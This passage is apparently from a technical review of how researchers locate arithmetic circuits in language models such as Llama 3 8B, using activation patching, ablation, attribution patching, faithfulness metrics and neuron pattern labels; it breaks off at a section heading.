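Ablation replaces an activation with a fixed value instead of one taken from a second prompt. Zero ablation sets it to zero, and mean ablation sets it to its average over some set of prompts. Suppose a neuron's activation at the "=" is 3.5 for "226 - 68 =" and averages 3.0 over all arithmetic prompts. Zero ablation removes all 3.5, including the 3.0 that later layers receive on average, while mean ablation removes only the 0.5 difference from that average.

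*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to treat zero as a neutral value for a model. If a neuron steadily contributes 3.0, later layers may rely on that value. Mean ablation avoids this problem, but the prompts chosen for the average determine what information it removes. Nikankin and colleagues average over all arithmetic prompts at each position, so the ablation preserves whatever these prompts have in common, such as the fact that the answer is a number.

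Mean ablation can also detect parts of a network that patching misses. In one task in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, but the name differs from pair to pair. Patching within a pair leaves the name in place, so it misses the part of the network that copies the name. Averaging over all pairs removes the name, which exposes that part. But Heimersheim and Nanda prefer patching because it tends to keep the model closer to states that occur naturally. Setting thousands of neurons to their averages at once produces a combination of activations that probably no prompt would.

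### Cheaper ways to find candidates

Exact patching of every neuron is expensive. Testing each of GPT-J's 459,000 neurons at one position on 100 prompts takes about 46 million runs. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate. It measures how steeply the score $m$ changes when the activation $a$ changes slightly, then assumes that this slope holds all the way to the counterfactual value $a'$:

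$$\Delta m \approx (a' - a)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a}$$

One backward pass gives the slopes for all neurons at once, so 100 prompt pairs take about 300 passes (two forward and one backward per pair). Naganna and colleagues use this estimate to pick 2,000 candidates per layer, then measure their effects exactly by patching and keep 200.

They use E as the score $m$, which has a curious consequence. For very small changes, the relative change in a probability equals the change in its logarithm, so the slope of E at the unpatched run is

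$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial a} = \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial a}\left(z_{r'} - z_r\right)$$

which is half the slope of a logit difference. In the first worked example, the logit of "158" falls by 3.0 relative to "38". If that difference changes in a straight line with the activation, attribution patching estimates E at 1.5, although its exact value is 5. The first stage therefore ranks neurons by a more even-handed measure than the second. Keeping ten times as many candidates as they finally need is a sensible precaution, because a neuron that the first stage drops never gets an exact test.

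The straight-line assumption can fail badly. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023), the estimates for connections between components explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores and were typically about twice the exact scores. *AtP* (2024) traces many missed components to attention heads whose attention is already close to all or nothing. In these heads, small changes have no visible effect, but a full swap does.

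Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the leading error as $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $\delta$ is the change in activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the score. They found that most of this curvature comes from the layers after the patched component. For the five most influential attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, the average error was about 20% of the range of true effects on the names task and 53% on a factual task. Adding the second-order term in five small steps reduced the error on the names task to 3.5%.

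Neurons' effects seem easier to estimate. When Zhang and Wang patched neurons after the activation function, as the arithmetic studies do, the correction reduced the error by only 2% to 7%. They attribute this to the response already being nearly linear. None of their tasks involved sums, so this only indirectly supports using the estimate on arithmetic neurons.

Linear probes help researchers decide which layers to search. Nikankin and colleagues trained a separate linear classifier for each layer and position to pick the answer out of 1,000 numbers. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, from layer 16 on. Naganna and colleagues used roughly 9,000 to 10,000 correctly answered prompts per model and format for their probes, with a fifth held back for testing. They too restricted their search to the last position and layers from 16 up.

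Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, separate methods that only observe a model, such as probing, from those that intervene on it. A successful probe shows that a linear classifier can extract the answer from the vector, but the later layers may use other directions of the vector, or not use that information at all. A failed probe isn't conclusive either, because the information may be present in a form that no linear classifier can extract. To connect a probe to the mechanism, we would have to change the vector along the direction the probe reads and see whether the model's answer changes.

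### What a faithfulness of 0.96 means

Once researchers have selected a circuit, they usually test it as a whole by ablating everything outside it. Nikankin and colleagues compute the normalised logit $NL$, which is the correct token's logit divided by the largest logit, and rescale it:

$$F(C) = \frac{NL(C) - NL(\varnothing)}{NL(M) - NL(\varnothing)}, \qquad NL = \frac{z_{\text{correct}}}{\max_t z_t}$$

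Here $C$ is the circuit, $M$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with every component mean-ablated. $NL(M)$ is 1 because the test uses only prompts that the model answers correctly. Their arithmetic circuit for Llama 3 8B scores 0.96 on average, which they describe as accounting for 96% of the model's performance.

This is not the same as getting 96% of the answers right. Suppose the circuit gives the correct token a logit of 19.6 and a wrong one 20, and that $NL(\varnothing)$ is 0.5. Then $NL(C)$ is 19.6 / 20 = 0.98, and

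$$F = \frac{0.98 - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 0.96$$

The circuit assigns the wrong token about 1.5 times the probability of the right one, so it answers incorrectly. In principle, a circuit could score 0.96 on every prompt and never answer correctly.

The ratio also changes when the same constant is added to every logit, even though this leaves all probabilities unchanged. Adding 20, for example, turns 19.6 / 20 into 39.6 / 40, or 0.99. Part of this change may cancel in $F$. If the fully ablated model had logits of 5 for the right token and 10 for the top one, its ratio would rise from 0.5 to 25 / 30 = 0.83, and $F$ would fall from 0.96 to 0.94. A score based on a logit difference would stay the same.

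A circuit's score also depends on which parts of the model stay intact during the test. Naganna and colleagues ablate only the neurons in layer 16 and above that are outside the circuit, leaving all attention heads and earlier neurons intact. However, their zero point is a model with everything ablated, so a circuit with no late neurons could still score above zero because of the intact parts. A stricter comparison would keep the same parts intact and select late neurons at random. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses this kind of control, comparing every circuit with 100 random ones of the same size.

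### Necessity, sufficiency and completeness

A set of neurons is necessary for a task if the model fails without it, and sufficient if the model still succeeds when we ablate everything else. Naganna and colleagues call the two tests "knockout" and "keep-only". A circuit is complete if it includes everything the model uses for the task, so that what lies outside it can't do the job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, measure both sides with a logit difference $m$, averaged over prompts:

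$$\text{Faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{Completeness} = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where $\overline{C}$ is everything outside the circuit. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so confusingly, a low completeness score is good.

The meaning of "sufficient" varies between papers. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) calls a component sufficient if patching it has about the same effect as changing the subject of the sentence from singular to plural. This is a much weaker requirement than solving the task with everything else ablated, because the rest of the model stays intact.

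Redundancy can make important neurons look unimportant. Suppose "158" leads "168" by 4 logits, and neurons A and B each add 3 logits to that lead. If we ablate either one, the lead shrinks to 1 and the answer is still right. If we ablate both, "168" leads by 2. Ablating one neuron at a time and measuring only accuracy would therefore miss the effect of both. A circuit that contained A but not B would also pass a sufficiency test based on accuracy, even though it omits half of what the full model uses.

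The logit difference would have revealed both neurons here, because each ablation lowers it by 3. It is less useful when other parts of the network compensate for the ablation. In the names task, some attention heads have little effect until another head is ablated, and then they replace part of its effect. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups offset about 70% of the drop. If that happened here, ablating A would lower the logit difference by only 0.9, so A would look less than a third as important as it is.

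A natural remedy is to ablate several components together. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes the main circuit, then looks for components that have become important as a result. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reran its full search after deleting the circuit it had found, and found no strong, compact backup in any of four models. This result does not rule out a backup spread across many components.

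Redundancy is one example of an interaction, where the effect of one component depends on the state of another. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) worked out how much patching one component at a time can miss. In an idealised case with linear connections between components, they allowed the output to be any cubic polynomial of the components' values. With two components, such a polynomial has 10 coefficients, and single patches provide at most 7 independent constraints on them. The gap widens as components are added, and with five there are 56 coefficients and at most 16 constraints.

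Real interactions may still be small. For one well-studied pair of heads in the names circuit, Kadu and colleagues found that changing the earlier head altered the later head's effect by a median of only 2.6% of its typical size. But they needed joint interventions to find this out. Measuring each neuron's effect separately on an arithmetic problem doesn't show whether the neurons' combined effect equals the total of their individual effects.

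### How far the results depend on the method

Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting a prompt: swapping in other valid words or numbers, as the arithmetic studies do, and adding random noise to the token vectors. On factual questions in GPT-2 XL, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as swapping did. For addition and subtraction in GPT-J, however, swapping numbers concentrated the effect in particular MLP layers up to four times as sharply as noise did. For multiplication, the two methods nearly agreed. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping, because noise can push the model into states that never occur in normal use.

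In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) tested the same circuit in different ways. The names circuit had originally scored 87%, but it could score above 100% or below 0% depending on whether they ablated whole components or single connections, used averages or values from other prompts, and covered all positions or only some. The order of averaging also mattered. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 10 and 1 and the circuit's are 8 and 2, dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 91%, while averaging the two ratios gives 140%.

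Miller and colleagues conclude that the choice of ablation partly defines the task. Zero ablation tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model produce a name at all, whereas mean ablation over similar sentences tests only for the part that chooses between names. Similarly, mean ablation over arithmetic prompts preserves the information that a number should come next, so the circuit only has to compute which number. That may well be the test we want, but two faithfulness scores are comparable only if the ablations match.

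A good average can also hide poor agreement on particular prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) measured a faithfulness of 0.956 for the names circuit under mean ablation. The circuit agreed with GPT-2 on 99.5% of the prompts that GPT-2 answers correctly, but on only 15.2% of those it gets wrong. On the other prompts that GPT-2 gets wrong, the circuit gave the right name, so it lacked whatever caused the mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues added 63 attention-head outputs at specific positions, agreement on errors in a separate test rose from 14% to 75%, while agreement on correct prompts fell by 0.4 percentage points. Nikankin and colleagues and Naganna and colleagues evaluate their arithmetic circuits only on sums that the model gets right, so their faithfulness scores can't show whether the circuits reproduce the model's errors.

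## The arithmetic circuit, from layers to a few neurons

Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads and about 459,000 neurons, but its answer to a sum depends noticeably on only a small share of each. Researchers found that share by narrowing their search from whole layers to heads and then to single neurons.

### Whole layers

Stolfo and colleagues asked GPT-J questions such as "How much is 25 plus 7?", with numbers from 1 to 300 and two solved examples before each question. They used six wordings per operator and made 50 pairs of prompts for each. They then took the output of one attention or MLP layer at one position in the first prompt and patched it into the second.

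The patches had large effects in three places: the first MLP layer at the positions of the two numbers, attention layers 11 to 18 (counting from 0) at the last position, and the MLP layers around layer 20, also at the last position. The effect of the first MLP layer is expected, because everything computed from a number depends on its vector at the start.

Stolfo and colleagues added up the effects of all MLP outputs on a logarithmic scale and calculated what share came from the second half of the network at the last position. In GPT-J, this share was 40.2% when the two prompts in a pair had different answers and 4.4% when they had the same answer. The corresponding shares were 43.2% and 5.8% in Pythia 2.8B, and 36.1% and 7.5% in LLaMA 7B, where they could test only one-digit answers.

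Part of the fall comes from the score, because when both prompts have the same answer, its gain and loss terms refer to the same token and partly cancel. This shrinks weak effects more than strong ones. The shift in the peak is better evidence. At the last position, MLP layers 19 and 20 had the largest effects when the answers differed, and layers 14 to 18 did when the answers were the same. The attention effects peaked at layer 13 in both cases, as we would expect if attention carries the operands and later MLP layers work out the result.

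The late MLP layers matter much less when GPT-J only has to find a number in the prompt. Their share was 8.7% on questions about how many of one item a person has, and 4.2% on factual questions. So these layers do more than prepare a number for output. In Pythia 2.8B, their share rose from 13.5% to 24.7% after fine-tuning on a harder task, problems with three numbers, which brought the model's accuracy to about 40%.

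Stolfo and colleagues also ran a finer test on layer 19 of GPT-J, patching the 4,096 entries of the MLP's output vector. They call these entries neurons, but later studies count the MLP's 16,384 hidden units instead. They ranked the entries by effect and compared the top 400 across tasks. Sums written in digits and sums written in words shared 50% of their top entries, while sums and number look-ups shared 22% to 23%. Sums and factual questions shared 9% to 10%, about what would be expected by chance.

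### The heads that fetch the numbers

In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) tested attention heads one by one in two Llama 2 models. Their counterfactual prompts removed the calculation but kept the numbers, so that "42 plus 34 is equal to" became "42 nothing 34 is equal to". This method finds heads that matter because the prompt calls for a calculation, but it may miss heads that only pass on which numbers are involved.

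In the 7-billion-weight model, fewer than 5% of heads lowered the right answer's logit by more than 5% when patched, and most of those were in layers 12 to 17. Some attend mainly to the numbers and others to the operator. Accuracy fell by around 70% when Zhang and colleagues knocked out these heads, and by no more than about 2% when they knocked out random ones.

MLP layers 0 to 16 had almost no effect in this test, whereas Stolfo and colleagues found a large effect in the first MLP layer. Both results can be true, because Zhang and colleagues measured only each component's direct effect on the output at the last position. A layer that prepares the numbers at their own positions would score zero on this test, even if the answer depended heavily on it.

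Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*, removed each of the 1,024 heads of the original Llama 7B in turn and measured its accuracy on 1,600 two-digit problems. The full model got 74.8% right. Removing any one of 976 heads cost at most about 2 points, and only three heads cost 10 points or more. These heads also specialise to some degree:

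| Accuracy | Full model | Without head 22 in layer 17 | Without head 19 in layer 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 96.8% | 42.9% | 92.5% |
| Subtraction | 94.4% | 72.3% | 93.2% |
| Multiplication | 56.6% | 50.5% | 51.3% |
| Division | 51.4% | 48.2% | 13.8% |

Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these heads store memorised one-digit facts, such as 5 + 2 = 7. They argue that the most important head can't be there just for carrying, because removing it hurts additions with a carry (a loss of 57.1 points) about as much as additions without one (59.2 points), and both kinds need the one-digit facts. But removing a head that only passes on one of the numbers would also hurt both kinds, since every addition needs both of its numbers. The attention patterns that Zhang and colleagues found in Llama 2 make this second explanation the simpler one.

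### When the numbers arrive

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, asked how long Llama 3 8B can wait before it brings the numbers together. They used sums of three numbers from 0 to 100, and stripped the model down in three steps:

1. They ran the early layers without letting any position learn about the other numbers. To do this, they replaced the vector at each position with its average over many prompts that have the same token there but different numbers elsewhere. The averaged vector for "42" still represents 42 as part of a sum, but contains nothing about the particular numbers around it.
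2. In the remaining layers, they let only the last position attend to the other positions.
3. They then cut the last position off as well, except in a few layers right after the early ones.

Delaying the calculation until after layer 14 barely reduced the model's accuracy, but delaying it until after layer 15 made accuracy collapse. From layer 15 on, the model needed attention between positions only in layers 15 and 16. This restricted version still solved 99.5% of the sums that the full model gets right.

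In the stripped-down model, the position of the second number never receives the first, so no partial sum can form there, and all the adding happens at the last position. The timing also fits Yan's finding that replacing the last position's vector with one from another sum carries over that sum's answer only from layer 17 onwards. Before layer 17, the last position is still missing a number, which attention in layer 16 moves there.

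The experiment doesn't show when information about the operator reaches the last position, because Mamidanna and colleagues averaged over prompts with the same operator. The averaged vectors could already contain "plus" or "minus" at that position.

The stripped-down model kept 95.5% accuracy on three-number addition after Mamidanna and colleagues removed 59 of the 64 heads in layers 15 and 16. Three of the five remaining heads attend to the first, second and third number respectively. The best stripped-down versions of GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B started transfer after only nine layers, needed seven or eight layers for it, and solved just 62% to 65% of the two-number additions that the full models get right.

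### The circuit in Llama 3 8B

Nikankin and colleagues patched every head and MLP layer of Llama 3 8B at each of the four positions in prompts such as "226 - 68 =". They used 100 prompts per operator to find the circuit and another 100 to test it. They left solved examples out of the prompts so that the circuit would not include heads that only process those examples.

The circuit begins with the first MLP layer, which adds information about each number at that number's position. The layer responds to "68" the same way wherever it appears, because no important attention head has moved information between those positions by then and Llama 3 adds information about word order only inside attention. One of the layer's neurons activates on numbers above 100, and another on numbers near 17 or 170. About 1% of the layer's neurons are enough for high faithfulness.

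Three heads then do most of the copying to the last position, for all four operators. In their names, L stands for the layer and H for the head:

- L2H2 copies the operator.
- L15H13 copies the second number.
- L16H21 copies the first number.

L15H13 and L16H21 are also among the heads that Mamidanna and colleagues found with a different method. To check what these heads carry, Nikankin and colleagues blocked all earlier attention into the position that each one copies from. The circuit worked just as well, so the heads bring only information about the copied token to the "=".

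The heads may still be more complex than "copying" suggests. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) breaks the attention layers of Llama 3.1 8B into many smaller learned units. Each arithmetic unit fetches only certain operands, following several unrelated patterns.

The table shows how many heads each operator needs if all MLP layers stay intact. The last column gives the share of two-number problems that Mamidanna and colleagues' stripped-down Llama 3 8B still solves, out of those that the full model gets right.

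| Operator | Heads in the circuit | Faithfulness | Solved with transfer only in layers 15 and 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 6 | 0.97 | 85% |
| Subtraction | 6 | 0.98 | 99% |
| Multiplication | 20 | 0.90 | 71% |
| Division | 6 | 0.96 | 89% |

Faithfulness is a ratio of logits and the last column counts right answers, so the two measures aren't comparable, but multiplication does worst on both. Five of its 20 heads are in layers 17 to 22, after attention stops mattering for addition. The model probably moves some information to the last position later for multiplication than for addition, and the stripped-down model can't do that. Together, the four circuits use 22 different heads, about 2% of the total.

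Estimates of when the answer appears at the last position vary with the method. Nikankin and colleagues could recover it with linear probes from layer 16, whereas the probes of Naganna and colleagues first passed 50% accuracy at layer 19 and peaked at 92% at layer 29. Naganna and colleagues had fewer than ten prompts per possible answer, which may be why their probes succeeded later. With the logit lens, Mamidanna and colleagues found the right answer among the top three tokens only from about layer 24. It makes sense that the lens finds the answer last, because it can only detect an answer that is already in the output format.

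The lens also shows two late heads, L26H3 and L28H18, whose outputs consistently favor the right answer. But *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) lists both as causally redundant for three-number sums, along with MLP layers 29 and 31. The heads are probably repeating an answer the model already has.

### Ranking single neurons

Nikankin and colleagues then patched each neuron in the second half of the network at the "=" position and ranked the neurons within each layer by their average effect. In layer 17, for example, a few neurons had a large effect and most had hardly any. To find how many neurons were needed, they kept the top neurons in each layer and mean-ablated the others. Faithfulness was high with about 200 neurons per layer, which is 1.4% of the layer's 14,336 neurons ("roughly 1.5%" in the paper). The same experiments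 on Llama 3 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J also found that a small subset is enough.

This result is less surprising given that mean ablation keeps the average output of the other 98.6% of neurons, which preserves whatever the prompts have in common. The experiment shows that about 200 neurons per layer carry most of what differs between one sum and the next.

Naganna and colleagues got a similar number with their own ranking. For addition and subtraction, keeping roughly 100 to 500 neurons per layer brought faithfulness close to that of the full model, and random sets of the same size did much worse. Faithfulness improved more gradually for multiplication and division.

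Yu and Ananiadou used a score that takes less compute and needs no patching. They calculated how much adding a neuron's output to the residual stream raises the log-probability of the predicted token, then compared this score with and without head 22 in layer 17. For "3+5=", the neuron whose score changed most was in layer 28. Its value vector promotes "8", "eight", "VIII" and the words for eight in several other languages. Removing the head cut the neuron's activation from 6.2 to 0.95.

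For each one-digit addition and subtraction problem, Yu and Ananiadou then chose the neurons that most promoted the token the model was about to give. Ablating the top 99 brought accuracy to zero, while ablating all the other neurons in layers 17 to 31, about 165,000 of them, lowered it by only 3.9%. The second result isn't very surprising, because if we keep the neurons that push towards "8" whenever the answer is 8, the model is likely to still answer 8. And since the 99 neurons were chosen separately for each problem, the total number that handle one-digit arithmetic could be much larger.

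### Neurons shared between operators

Nikankin and colleagues treat addition, subtraction, multiplication and division as four separate circuits at this level because the top neurons differ from one operator to another. The sets of top neurons for two operators had an average intersection over union (the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one) of 54%.

With 3,200 neurons per operator, an overlap of 54% means that two operators share about 2,240 neurons, out of 4,160 in the combined set. About 70% of the neurons for addition, for example, would also be used for subtraction. Nikankin and colleagues write that roughly 45% of each operator's neurons are unique to it, but this figure seems to be a share of the combined set rather than of one operator's neurons. Two random selections of 200 neurons from the same layer would share only about three, an overlap of less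 than 1%.

Baeumel and colleagues found much less overlap between addition and subtraction. They ranked neurons separately for the units, tens and hundreds digits, using the Fisher score, which is high if a neuron's activation differs clearly between groups of prompts and varies little within each group. In layers 15 to 17, addition and subtraction shared between 2% and 36% of their top 50 neurons, depending on the layer and the digit. The lower overlap may come from the ranking method. A neuron that promotes results between 150 and 180 can help with either operator and would rank high by its effect on the answer, but it hardly distinguishes one units digit from another.

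### What "sparse" means here

Two hundred neurons in each of 16 layers is 3,200 neurons per operator. That is about 1.4% of the 229,000 neurons in the second half of Llama 3 8B, but still far too many to inspect by hand.

The count also leaves out the first half of the network, where Nikankin and colleagues kept every neuron in their main test. They tested the first MLP layer separately, but kept every neuron in layers 1 to 15 in both tests. Naganna and colleagues also kept all the attention heads. The early layers matter. When Yu and Ananiadou ablated 1,953 early neurons in Llama 7B that seem to represent numbers or operations, about 1% of the neurons in layers 0 to 15, accuracy on one-digit problems fell by 53.9%. Ablating the same number of random early neurons lowered it by 2.6%.

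Using 200 neurons per layer also gives layer 31 as many neurons as layer 17, even though the MLP in layer 31 looks redundant for three-number sums. Ranking neurons across all layers might achieve the same faithfulness with fewer neurons, distributed quite differently.

Other studies report very different numbers of neurons. Kantamneni and Tegmark needed 4,587 in GPT-J, while Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, singled out 28 in Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows what each number counts.

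| Source | Neurons | Where | What the number means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and Ananiadou | 99 | Layers 17 to 31 of Llama 7B | Enough to keep most one-digit answers right, with a new set for each problem |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 3,200 | Second half of Llama 3 8B | Enough for high faithfulness on one operator, with 200 per layer |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | 4,587 | All layers of GPT-J | Enough for 80% accuracy on addition with all other neurons ablated |
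| Feucht and colleagues | 28 | Layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons in one layer that add numbers, months, weekdays and hours |

Even within one study, the number of neurons depends on which effects are counted. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that about 700 of their 4,587 neurons account for 80% of the direct effect on the output. Many of the others presumably work through later layers, so a count based on direct effects would exclude them.

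The number of neurons found also depends on whether a test keeps the chosen neurons or removes them. The figure of 320 neurons that sometimes appears in this literature comes from a knockout test, which removes them, and breaking an answer can take far fewer neurons than preserving it. Suppose that 640 neurons together add 10 logits in favour of the right answer and the rest of the model favours a wrong answer by 6, so the right answer leads by 4. The 40 strongest neurons add 0.1 each and the other 600 add 0.01 each. Removing the 40 strongest eliminates the lead. Keeping only those 40 leaves the right answer 2 logits behind, and we have to keep another 200 neurons to reach a tie. The same model would therefore give a count of 40 in the first test and over 240 in the second.

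## Neurons as detectors of number patterns

Patching identifies 3,200 neurons per operator in the second half of Llama 3 8B, but it doesn't show what they respond to. To find out, Nikankin and colleagues plotted the neurons' activations over many problems, listed the number patterns they saw, and wrote an algorithm that checks each neuron against the list. It found a match for 91% of the neurons. This is the main evidence that arithmetic neurons detect simple patterns, and its strength depends on how hard it is for a neuron to match one.

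### Reading an activation grid

Nikankin and colleagues' activation grids cover every pair of numbers from 0 to 300, with the first number running up the vertical axis and the second along the horizontal axis. Horizontal or vertical stripes mean that only one of the numbers matters. Other shapes involve both:

| Shape | What the activation depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rectangular block | Whether each number lies in its own range | Both numbers below 100 |
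| Evenly spaced dots | The last digits of both numbers | A 6 and an 8, as in 226 - 68 |
| Diagonal band, falling to the right | The sum | Sums from 150 to 180 |
| Diagonal band, rising to the right | The difference | Differences from 150 to 180 |
| Parallel diagonals, ten squares apart | The last digit of the sum or difference | Results ending in 8 |
| Curved band | The product | 2 × 80 and 4 × 40 |
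| Wedge that starts at the 0 corner | The result of integer division | All pairs that give 3 |

Neuron 12439 in layer 24 has a band for subtraction results between 150 and 180. About 4,200 of the 45,451 permitted subtractions have results in that range, including 226 - 68.

A single axis is enough for neurons in the first MLP layer, such as neuron 7101, which responds to numbers above 100, and neuron 8969, which responds to numbers that end in 8. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that later neurons use such features to build more complex patterns. For example, a late neuron that responds when the second number ends in 8 would show vertical stripes ten squares apart, but that spacing would also fit Kantamneni and Tegmark's account of numbers as waves.

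### Five types of pattern

Nikankin and colleagues' list has five types. The first three can apply to either operand or to the result.

- Range: the number lies between two limits. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, the ranges span 10, 30, 50 or 100. Neuron 12439 belongs here.
- Modulo: the number leaves a certain remainder when divided by 2 to 9, 11, 13 or 15. Neuron 9988 in layer 30 responds to multiples of 13 in multiplication. The ten numbers that its value vector promotes most, among them 585, 936 and 364, are all multiples of 13.
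- Digit pattern: the number, written with three digits, matches a template in which a dot stands for any digit. The template "1.2" covers 102, 112 and so on up to 192, and "..8" covers every number that ends in 8.
- Identical operands: the two numbers are equal. Neuron 8806 in layer 30 activates on subtractions like 68 - 68, and the tokens it promotes most are "0" and "000".
- Multiple results, for division only: the neuron promotes two to four unrelated answers. For neuron 9306 in layer 24, these are 1, 2, 7 and 8.

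A neuron can have several labels, and some labels describe nearly the same thing. In subtraction, "identical operands" and "the result is 000" cover the same problems. The labels are also approximate, because the list contains only some of the possible ranges. For example, a neuron that activates when the second number is between 105 and 205 gets the label "100 to 200".

A neuron's value vector sometimes suggests a better description than its label does. Neuron 9208 in layer 31 has labels for sums from 240 to 270, sums from 250 to 300 and sums with a 5 in the tens place, but the ten numbers it promotes most are exactly 250 to 259. Neuron 1647 in layer 29 is labeled "the result is a multiple of 8", but its top ten numbers, which include 192, 384, 576 and 768, are all multiples of 16. Such numbers are common in computing, so the neuron may respond to a familiar group of numbers rather than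 to divisibility.

Other neurons seem to treat a number partly as a string of digits. A multiplication neuron labeled "150 to 180" promotes 170 and 160, but also 17 and 16. The first-layer neuron for numbers near 17 or 170 would need two labels from the list, although "starts with 17" describes it fairly well.

### Direct and indirect heuristics

Nikankin and colleagues distinguish two roles for these neurons. The activation of a direct heuristic neuron, such as neuron 12439, depends on both operands, and its value vector promotes the results that fit the pattern. The activation of an indirect heuristic neuron typically depends on one operand, and its value vector often supplies a feature to later layers instead of promoting answers.

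Neuron 10226 in layer 16 is a fairly clear example of the indirect kind. On addition problems, it activates when the numbers are small, with labels such as "the first number is from 0 to 50". The numbers it promotes most are 922, 169, 322, 258 and 873, which have no obvious connection to small operands or their sums.

The tokens a neuron promotes can follow a clear pattern and still be wrong answers, as with neuron 1463 in layer 17. Its labels are "the first number leaves remainder 2 when divided by 5" and the same for the second number. Nine of its ten most promoted tokens end in 2, including 542, 792 and 372. But if both numbers leave remainder 2, their sum leaves remainder 4 and so ends in 4 or 9. The neuron seems to pass information about the operands to later layers rather than promote the answer directly, unless its direct effect is a mistake that other neurons outweigh. To tell which,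 we would have to measure its effect through later layers, for instance with path patching.

### How a neuron gets its label

The algorithm runs separately for each neuron, operator and candidate pattern:

1. Record the neuron's activation at the "=" for every problem.
2. If the pattern is direct, multiply each activation by the static score of the correct answer. For 226 - 68, this is the score that the neuron's value vector gives "158".
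3. List all the problems that fit the pattern, and call their number $k$.
4. List the $k$ problems with the highest values from step 1 or 2.
5. Divide the number of problems that are on both lists by $k$. If the result is at least 0.6, the neuron gets the label.

For differences from 150 to 180 inclusive, $k$ is 4,216, so to match this pattern neuron 12439 must have at least 2,530 of these problems among its top 4,216. Nikankin and colleagues chose the 60% threshold as a compromise between false matches and missed ones. They estimated both by hand because there are no known correct labels.

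Step 2 is useful for gated neurons, because a negative activation multiplied by a negative score correctly counts as support for the answer. But it also allows a match to come from the value vector alone. Suppose a neuron has an activation of exactly 1 on every problem, and its value vector gives the highest scores to the numbers from 150 to 180. The products are then highest for problems with those answers, so the neuron gets the label "results from 150 to 180" without detecting anything. This neuron would probably not make the top 200 in its layer, because patching it would change nothing. But a neuron whose match comes only partly from its value vector could, so a direct label is more convincing if the raw activation grid shows the same pattern.

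### What a 60% match is worth

The 60% threshold is much stricter for some patterns than for others. If $k$ of $N$ problems fit a pattern, a random selection of $k$ problems would overlap with them by $k/N$ on average. A neuron whose activations are unrelated to the pattern would therefore reach an overlap of about 50% for a parity pattern, such as "the first number is even", but only a few percent for a range of ten.

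The table gives chance levels for operands from 0 to 300. The last column rescales a 60% match so that 0% is chance and 100% is a perfect match, using $(0.6 - p)/(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the chance level.

| Pattern | Operator | Overlap by chance | 60% match, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second number from 0 to 100 | Subtraction | 56% | 10% |
| First number is even | Addition | 50% | 20% |
| First number from 0 to 100 | Addition | 34% | 40% |
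| Result ends in 8 | Addition | 10% | 56% |
| Result from 150 to 180 | Subtraction | 9% | 56% |
| Result from 150 to 160 | Addition | 2% | 59% |
| Identical operands | Subtraction | 0.7% | 60% |

Random noise is not the main worry. With tens of thousands of problems, a neuron with truly random activations would stay very close to 50% on a parity pattern and practically never reach 60%. The problem is that real neurons respond to numbers in regular ways, so they can partly match a pattern that they don't detect. Take a neuron that responds only to results ending in 6 or 8 and treats all other results alike. Those two digits cover 20% of all problems. The remaining places in its top half go to a random mix of other problems, three eighths of which have an even result. The overlap with "the result is even" is then

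$$\frac{0.20 + 0.30 \times 0.375}{0.50} = 0.625$$

so the neuron gets a parity label, although it ignores three of the five even digits.

Division is a more extreme case, because 95.6% of division problems have a result from 0 to 10. Any two lists that each contain that share of the problems must have at least 95% of their entries in common, so every neuron in the model would match this range. Neuron 1402 in layer 25 has the label "the result is from 0 to 100", which applies to 99.7% of division problems. Nikankin and colleagues also report a division neuron that got no label, so their code must treat some broad ranges differently from the published description. Either way, labels for division are less trustworthy than the others.

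The 91% also depends on the number of candidate patterns, since a neuron counts if it matches any one of them. The modulo type alone has 83 combinations of divisor and remainder for each operand and for the result, or 249 in total. The published step sizes imply almost 180 more for result ranges in addition, and operand ranges and digit patterns add to that. Some of the patterns also come from the neurons under test. Nikankin and colleagues identified the types by looking at activation grids, and dropped divisors that no neuron matched. For the multiple-results type, the algorithm picks the answers from the neuron's own top problems, then checks whether those answers account for enough of the same problems.

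None of this shows that the labels are wrong. A match for neuron 12439 or for "multiples of 13" is very unlikely to be an accident. But the 91% combines such cases with much weaker ones, and it lacks a baseline. A good baseline would be the share of neurons that the same algorithm labels among those with little effect on arithmetic, or in an untrained network. If that share were 80%, the 91% would mean much less than if it were 10%.

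### Du and colleagues' attempt to reuse the method

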